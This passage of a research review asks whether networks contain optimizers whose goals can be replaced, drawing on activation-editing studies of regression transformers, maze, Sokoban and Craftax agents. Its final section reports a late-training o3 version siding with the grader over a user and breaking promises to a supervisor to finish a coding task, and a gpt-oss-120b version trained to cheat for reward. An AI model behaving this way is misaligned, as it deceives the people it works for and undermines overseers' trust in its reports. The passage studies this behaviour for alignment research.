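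One of their results bears more directly on the algorithm. Least squares predicts a weighted sum of the known outputs, so a large enough change to a single output can generally move the prediction to any value. In an eight-layer transformer, changing one output was generally not enough to do this. This agrees with earlier evidence that transformers respond less than proportionally to extreme outputs.

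Anwar and colleagues also trained transformers to resist altered prompts. After 500,000 steps of ordinary training, another 100,000 steps on altered prompts gave about as much resistance as 500,000 steps on altered prompts from the start. An already trained network can therefore change how it treats corrupted examples with at most a fifth as many steps on altered prompts as a network trained on them from the start. The target was still the true output, so this measures how much training it takes to change the method, not the objective.

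Hagiwara's *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (July 2026) found similar variety in much smaller networks, with two layers and one input variable. Hagiwara trained them to output the least-squares prediction itself. In the handmade version, layer normalization divides by the variance of x. So for each trained network, Hagiwara used 1,000 new prompts to measure the correlation between the reciprocal of the normalization's divisor and the reciprocal of the variance. A correlation near 1 suggests that the network uses the closed-form method. Hagiwara ran the training ten times, and the table shows five of the runs.

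| Run | Average squared error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00072 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.00139 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.00063 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.00074 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 0.00105 | 0.93 |

Only runs 1 and 9 had a correlation above 0.9. Run 4 was the most accurate of the ten, and run 8 was nearly as accurate as run 1, although its correlation was near zero. In run 1, a single entry of the final internal state nearly matched the least-squares prediction, apart from its sign. When Hagiwara set every other output weight to zero, the fitted line hardly changed. So the closed-form method explains most of what that network does, but other networks evidently reach the same answers differently. A November 2026 follow-up, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, builds the closed-form method into a masked version of the attention layer and acknowledges that the trained network is still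 not fully explained.

This variety makes it risky to generalize about a single optimizer inside regression transformers. All of these networks learned to predict well under squared error, so the variety is not a sign that their optimizers can be retargeted to other objectives.

### Edits that change which function the network predicts

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) edited the activations of a 16-layer regression transformer, a method that can show what a network uses. They trained the transformer on noisy problems with six input variables and three possible weight vectors. For each weight vector, they averaged the network's internal state over many long prompts and subtracted the average over all prompts. The result is a task vector, a direction in the activations that represents one function. On ordinary prompts,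 the internal state was close to a mixture of the three task vectors, in proportions that followed the probability of each function given the examples.

Yan and colleagues then replaced the mixture with one they chose. This reduced the root-mean-square difference between the network's predictions and those implied by the chosen mixture from 2.8 to 1.1. The internal state therefore partly controls which function the network predicts, regardless of the examples in the prompt.

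This comes close to redirecting a regression transformer, but it changes what the network infers from the data and leaves the loss unchanged. Suppose the three functions predict 0, 3 and 10 for a new input, and the mixture gives them weights of 60, 30 and 10 percent. The best answer under squared error is the weighted average, 1.9. Under absolute error, it is the weighted median, 0. Every mixture that Yan and colleagues inserted moved the output toward a weighted average. An edit that changed the objective from squared to absolute error would keep the mixture the same and move the answer from 1.9 to 0.

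Another of their experiments shows how to detect separate methods inside one network. They trained transformers on prompts, 90 percent of which used three common functions while the rest used many rare ones. In layers 9 to 12, they then suppressed the part of the internal state spanned by the task vectors. This undid about 84 percent of the network's gain from the examples on common functions but did not hurt performance on functions absent from training. Suppressing a different set of directions, found by optimization, undid 85 percent of the gain on new functions and only 3 percent on common ones. The network thus seems to use one method to recognize familiar functions and another to fit new ones. Averaging over known functions and ridge regression both minimize squared error, as in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, so switching between the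 methods does not change the loss function.

Other work on task vectors also concerns the function being learned or the method used to learn it. *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) studied regression problems with few nonzero weights. During training, the network went from fitting all the weights to fitting only the relevant ones, and its internal representations of the tasks changed at the same time. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) looked for task vectors in three-layer transformers trained on linear functions and sine waves, and varied the prompt format to find the conditions under which they emerge.

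### What would identify a replaceable objective

A limited search found no experiment in which editing a regression transformer's activations or weights changed the loss it minimized. Such an experiment could start by looking for where the network converts each error r into ℓ′(r), the derivative of the loss, which multiplies that example's input in the gradient. If one component computes this multiplier and the rest of the network only uses it, the objective is separable from the rest of the optimizer. Replacing the component's output with the sign of the error should then make the network minimize absolute error.

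The edited network must also be good at minimizing the new loss, and an improvement on one data set does not show that it is. Suppose the new loss is total absolute error, every x is 1, and the outputs are 0, 0 and 9. A least-squares network predicts 3, for a loss of 12, while the best prediction is the median, 0, for a loss of 9. An edit that divides every prediction by three would give 1 and reduce the loss to 10, which looks like partial success. On the outputs 9, 9 and 0, where the best prediction is 9, the same edit would change the prediction from 6 to 2 and raise the loss from 12 to 16. The edit should therefore bring the new loss close to its minimum on many data sets that were not used to find the edit.

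A researcher who inserts the sign of every error at each layer is doing part of the optimization, as with the relabelled handmade layers. A single stored value that sets the loss for all the layers would be more convincing, because the network would then compute the new multipliers itself.

Finally, the network should use the same machinery for each loss. A researcher could test this by repeating the suppression experiments of Yan and colleagues on a network that can already fit by both squared and absolute error, comparing losses instead of functions. If suppressing one set of directions harmed only squared-error answers and suppressing another harmed only absolute-error answers, the network would probably contain two routines. If both answers depended on the same directions, that would favor a shared optimizer, but only if the shared part included the updates toward a solution, because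 two separate routines could also share the layers that pair each x with its y.

*From Approximation to Emergence* describes four results that together make such a case strong. Copying the relevant internal state into another run should restore the behavior, removing that state should destroy it, substituting a simpler circuit should preserve it, and these effects should carry over to new examples. Any one of these results can mislead, because an edit can change several related quantities at once or put the network into a state that never occurs naturally. In a test for a replaceable objective, the behavior to restore would be minimizing a particular loss.

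## Attempts to redirect other networks

By editing other kinds of networks, researchers have changed where an agent was heading, which route it took, or what it did next. These experiments show what evidence for a replaceable goal could look like, and how easy it is to mistake a change of plan, or of a single action, for a change of goal.

### Moving the goal in a maze

Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent that learns the wrong goal in a maze, and Langosco and colleagues trained a similar one. They used reinforcement learning to train a network that sees a maze as an image, and rewarded it for reaching a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 block of squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead.

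Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for the cause inside the network, which has 3.5 million parameters. They first ran it on about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split, and it reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. Three distances, such as the number of steps from the split to the cheese, predicted its choice with 82.4 percent accuracy. The straight-line distance to the cheese also made a difference, even among mazes with the same number of steps to walk, although a planner looking for the shortest route would ignore it.

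About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 of these channels, the high values moved with the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced the activations in those 11 channels with ones recorded in other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the split changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mainly carry the position of the cheese, with a little other information.

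Mini and colleagues also redirected the agent with a much smaller edit, setting one of that layer's 32,768 activations, in channel 55, to a high value. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure the effect, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the move probabilities along the direct path to that square. For example, a path of two moves with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. On 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for an edit to all 11 channels.

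These scores are not success rates. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the agent would complete it without a detour only about 1 percent of the time. The average also covers easy and hard squares. The edits raised the score at every distance from the path between the start and the top-right corner, but their effect weakened farther from it. Putting real cheese on a square worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that Mini and colleagues did not find.

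They describe the network's goal representations as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". Their edit changed the goal's location, and the agent went to the new place as though the cheese were there. This is like moving the pin in a navigation program, which changes the destination while the program still looks for the fastest route. Another of their edits supports this reading. They recorded the difference that the cheese makes to the activations and subtracted it, and in many mazes the agent then behaved exactly as if the cheese were hidden. If this difference represented how much the cheese is worth, adding it a second time might be expected to make the agent seek cheese more strongly, but it did not.

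By Wentworth's definition, a process that can find a route to any square is retargetable across goals that are places. None of the edits gave the agent a different kind of goal, such as staying away from cheese or taking the longest route. Mini and colleagues also did not establish how the network finds its way, so it may not contain a search.

The cheese moved around within its 5 × 5 block during training, so it helped the network to treat the location as an input. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 networks, one for each block size from 1 × 1 to 15 × 15. The two with the smallest blocks never pursued cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 region. One network per size is weak evidence, but the result fits the expectation that a goal becomes an input only if it varies during training. A regression transformer's loss function never varies, so it would not be expected to become an input.

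### Changing the plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of the rules or a planning procedure. Its three recurrent layers run three times before each move.

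Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes were given only the 32 activations stored for that square, yet they did far better than probes given the board. Together, their predictions form a map of the agent's plan. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the plan grows forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until the two parts meet. The agent removes routes that turn out to be blocked, and if the plan takes two boxes to the same target, the agent redirects one of them. On average, the plans also became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving. This is much closer to the search in the 2019 definition of an optimizer than anything researchers have found in a regression transformer.

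To test whether the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. Without edits, the agent takes the short one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the direction for the first move of the long route to the square where that route begins. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in percent over 200 levels of each type, along with rates for edits that used random probes.

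| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Random probes | Box goes the long way | Random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Some sets of random directions worked far better than others, perhaps because almost any disturbance on the short route can divert the agent from it. The trained directions were still clearly better in every case.

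The edit specified only the beginning of the long route, and the agent worked out the rest, which is more than the relabelled regression layers could do. But the edit changed only the agent's plan, not its goal. An edit counted as successful only if the agent finished the level, so the agent was still pushing every box onto a target, just less efficiently.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed another network of the same design and found that individual channels store the plan, one direction of movement per channel. Editing the channels that hold the next action made the agent take a different move in about 99 percent of cases, and editing the channels for box movements did so in 86 percent. Success was measured one move at a time, so these results show control over the next action, not over where the agent ends up.

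Taufeeque and colleagues also traced how the network builds its plans. Filters in its weights extend a path one square at a time, and negative values at walls and other obstacles cut back paths that lead nowhere. When they made these filters 1.4 times as strong, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. The search therefore generalizes across levels. The paths start from whatever the network detects as a box or a target, so an edit that made an empty square look like a target might send a box there, much as the edit to channel 55 sent the other agent to an empty corner. The network has no obvious way to represent a goal such as keeping the boxes off the targets, because the rule that boxes go to targets is part of how the paths begin and end.

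Evidence that a network searches therefore doesn't show that its goal can be replaced. Even if someone proved that a regression transformer compares candidate weight vectors, the comparison could still have one criterion built in, as it does in the Sokoban agent.

### Grafting goals onto a game-playing agent

The blog post *Searching for Goals* describes a direct attempt to redirect a network's search, as Wentworth proposed. It calls redirection infeasible in Sokoban and instead uses Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. Players gather resources, make tools, fight monsters and earn rewards for increasingly difficult achievements. This variety of tasks seemed likely to encourage an agent to form subgoals and plan toward them. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters, trained for a billion steps.

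The first attempt used linear probes to look for goals in the agent's activations. The probes could predict which subgoal the agent would pursue, but probes given only the agent's observations were about as accurate. In this game, the surroundings and inventory often make the best next action obvious, so the probes' success is not evidence that the agent represents a goal. Steering the agent with the probes' directions also failed to make it pursue other goals. Both results concern only linear representations, and steering can fail even when an ability is present, as *The Elicitation Game* found in language models.

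The second attempt changed the weights. Copies of the agent trained for another 50 million steps, a twentieth of the original training, each with a different reward, such as one for killing cows, making torches or building bridges across water. A penalty kept changes to the weights small. Transplanting only a copy's most-changed weights into the original agent, between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million, was enough to make it perform as well on the new reward as the fully retrained copy.

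Each reward came with its own set of weights, and there was no common component that one could set to any goal. This is what one would expect if each goal needs its own changes, even though the agent looks easy to redirect. Most of the rewards were also for things the agent already did on the way to its usual achievements, so extra training on cows may just have strengthened an existing tendency to attack nearby cows. The post concludes that the agent has partly retargetable "goal-conditioned reflexes" and no retargetable long-horizon reasoning, though it calls the evidence from the weights inconclusive.

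The edit changed the agent's behavior over whole episodes, not just its next action. It seems to have done so by altering how the agent reacts at many separate moments, rather than by giving a planner a new goal. As with regression transformers, a useful control would be to train a network from random weights on the same rewards.

### Language models and gradient descent

Much of the interest in regression transformers came from the hope that large language models learn from their prompts in the same way. In 2022, Dai and colleagues argued that they do. They began by rewriting the output of linear attention as a fixed set of weights plus an example-dependent update with the same form as a gradient step. They then compared learning from examples in the prompt with fine-tuning on the same examples in GPT models, and found that the two changed the models' internal states in more similar directions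 than chance would predict.

The identity holds for any linear attention layer, so it cannot show that a particular network has learned gradient descent. The experiments are also weak evidence. To make fine-tuning resemble learning from a prompt, Dai and colleagues updated only the attention keys and values and used each example once. Also, any two changes that improve a model's answers are likely to be more alike than a helpful change and a random one. In 2023, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi compared fine-tuning with learning from a prompt in the language model LLaMA-7B. They found that the two altered its output probabilities differently and that the order of the examples affected them differently.

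*Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (Chandrupatla, Bangayan and Leng, 2026) describes a more direct test, which compares the errors of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, on regression problems with those of one gradient step and of GD++, the variant of gradient descent that fits deeper linear transformers. But the paper's reported language-model results come from commercial models on a classification task, so the test has not settled the question.

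### Goals stated in a prompt

The language models of 2026 are far easier to redirect than any regression transformer. A user can state a goal in ordinary words, and the model works toward it, often for many steps. A different instruction redirects the model without changing its weights. These models would clearly be retargetable if the term meant only that behavior follows a stated goal, whatever the mechanism.

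But several internal arrangements could produce this behavior. A model might have learned separate habits for many familiar goals and use the instruction to select one, like a circuit that contains several complete regression methods and a switch to choose among them. *Searching for Goals* suggests that language models may have picked up goals about almost anything from their training text. This explanation becomes less plausible as models meet more unusual combinations of demands. However, people describe new goals in terms of old ones, so it is hard to say when a goal is new.

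The search could also take place in the text that the model writes. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest way to get from Paris to Rome. The model lists five itineraries with their prices and picks the cheapest. If the user asks for the fastest way instead, the model lists travel times and picks the shortest. This is a search with a replaceable objective, but the objective and the candidates are both in the text. Each pass through the network only has to continue that text sensibly, which it could do without any internal component that holds a goal.

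*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies an agent that moves through a grid toward a goal. It tests whether a decoder can recover the agent's next ten actions from its activations, once just before the agent begins to reason in writing and once just after it finishes. If the decoder worked only on the later activations, the agent would probably have formed the plan while writing. If it worked on both, the network would have had a plan before writing anything, but its goal might still be built in, as in the Sokoban agent.

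Rohin Shah made a similar distinction in a forum exchange about OpenAI's o-series, models trained to reason at length before they answer. Another commenter thought these models made Shah's doubts about search look ironic, because they seemed to generate many candidates and discard the bad ones using an evaluator that anyone could replace. Shah replied that "you can get better results by thinking longer" is a very different claim from saying that a system has an explicitly represented goal that one could use to retarget its search. Shah had always expected longer thinking to help, but seriously doubted that the first AI systems to transform society would have such a goal, and was uncertain about later superintelligent ones.

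Shah agreed that people can redirect near-future systems by changing the prompt or the evaluator, and added that this was already true of every chatbot. Shah wrote that if it stayed true up to superintelligence, alignment would turn out not to be a problem. Proposals to retarget a search are meant for a system that pursues something other than what its instructions say. Such a system may follow prompts only as a means to its own goal, so the fact that it follows them is no reassurance. The important question about a language model is therefore whether training has given it an objective that persists when the instructions change.

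### What a model pursues when its grader disagrees

One candidate for such an objective is the approval of the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a version of OpenAI's o3 late in its training, before any safety training. The user asked for an odd number, but a block of data in the prompt indicated that the grader would reward an even one, and the model disregarded the user. The researchers selected this transcript as an illustration, so it does not show how common such behavior is.

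A systematic test is difficult because a model that optimizes for a high score and a model that does what its developers intend behave the same way whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Stating a conflict between these goals in the prompt does not work well, since a capable model may recognize that it is being tested. In one transcript, a model chose the users' preference and gave as its reason that graders would reward that choice.

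Højmark and colleagues therefore put the conflict into the model's training. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

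| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke promises at close to this 87 percent rate before it had read any of the documents, and it mostly stopped after training on documents in which the grader preferred honesty. Across 14 coding evaluations with more trivial conflicts, such as a preference for double quotation marks, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the results changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of another model, gpt-oss-120b, that had been trained to cheat on its tasks for reward. Its behavior shifted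 toward the grader's supposed preference by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

Højmark and colleagues changed the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards, and its behavior followed, just as the maze agent followed a false signal about where the cheese was. In both cases, the edit altered information about how to reach a target, and the response showed what the target was. The late version of o3 appears to have a fairly stable aim of doing what the grader rewards, which can produce opposite actions when those beliefs change. The experiment did not replace that aim with another or locate it inside the network. It also cannot show whether the model values approval for its own sake or seeks it for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification.

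*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways to tell from this which part of o3's training produced the effect.

Other researchers have asked why such an aim would emerge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore the hypothesis that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In the model, enough variety in training can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is very rare at the start, and the variety required grows as a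 power of that initial rarity.

An invented example shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a model trains on 10,000 episodes spread evenly over 10 environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn reward in at most 1,000 episodes, while working out what the grader checks for could earn reward in all 10,000. If the same episodes are spread over 1,000 environments, each trick can earn reward in at most 10, while the general strategy could still earn it in all 10,000. Hubinger and colleagues' model of search relies on the same effect.

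The environments in this kind of training have different success criteria, whereas the varied training that broadened regression transformers changed only their data. A model that encounters a new criterion in every environment benefits from working it out and acting on it, which requires some way for the criterion to affect the model's choices. A regression transformer would face similar pressure if each training prompt came with its own loss function.
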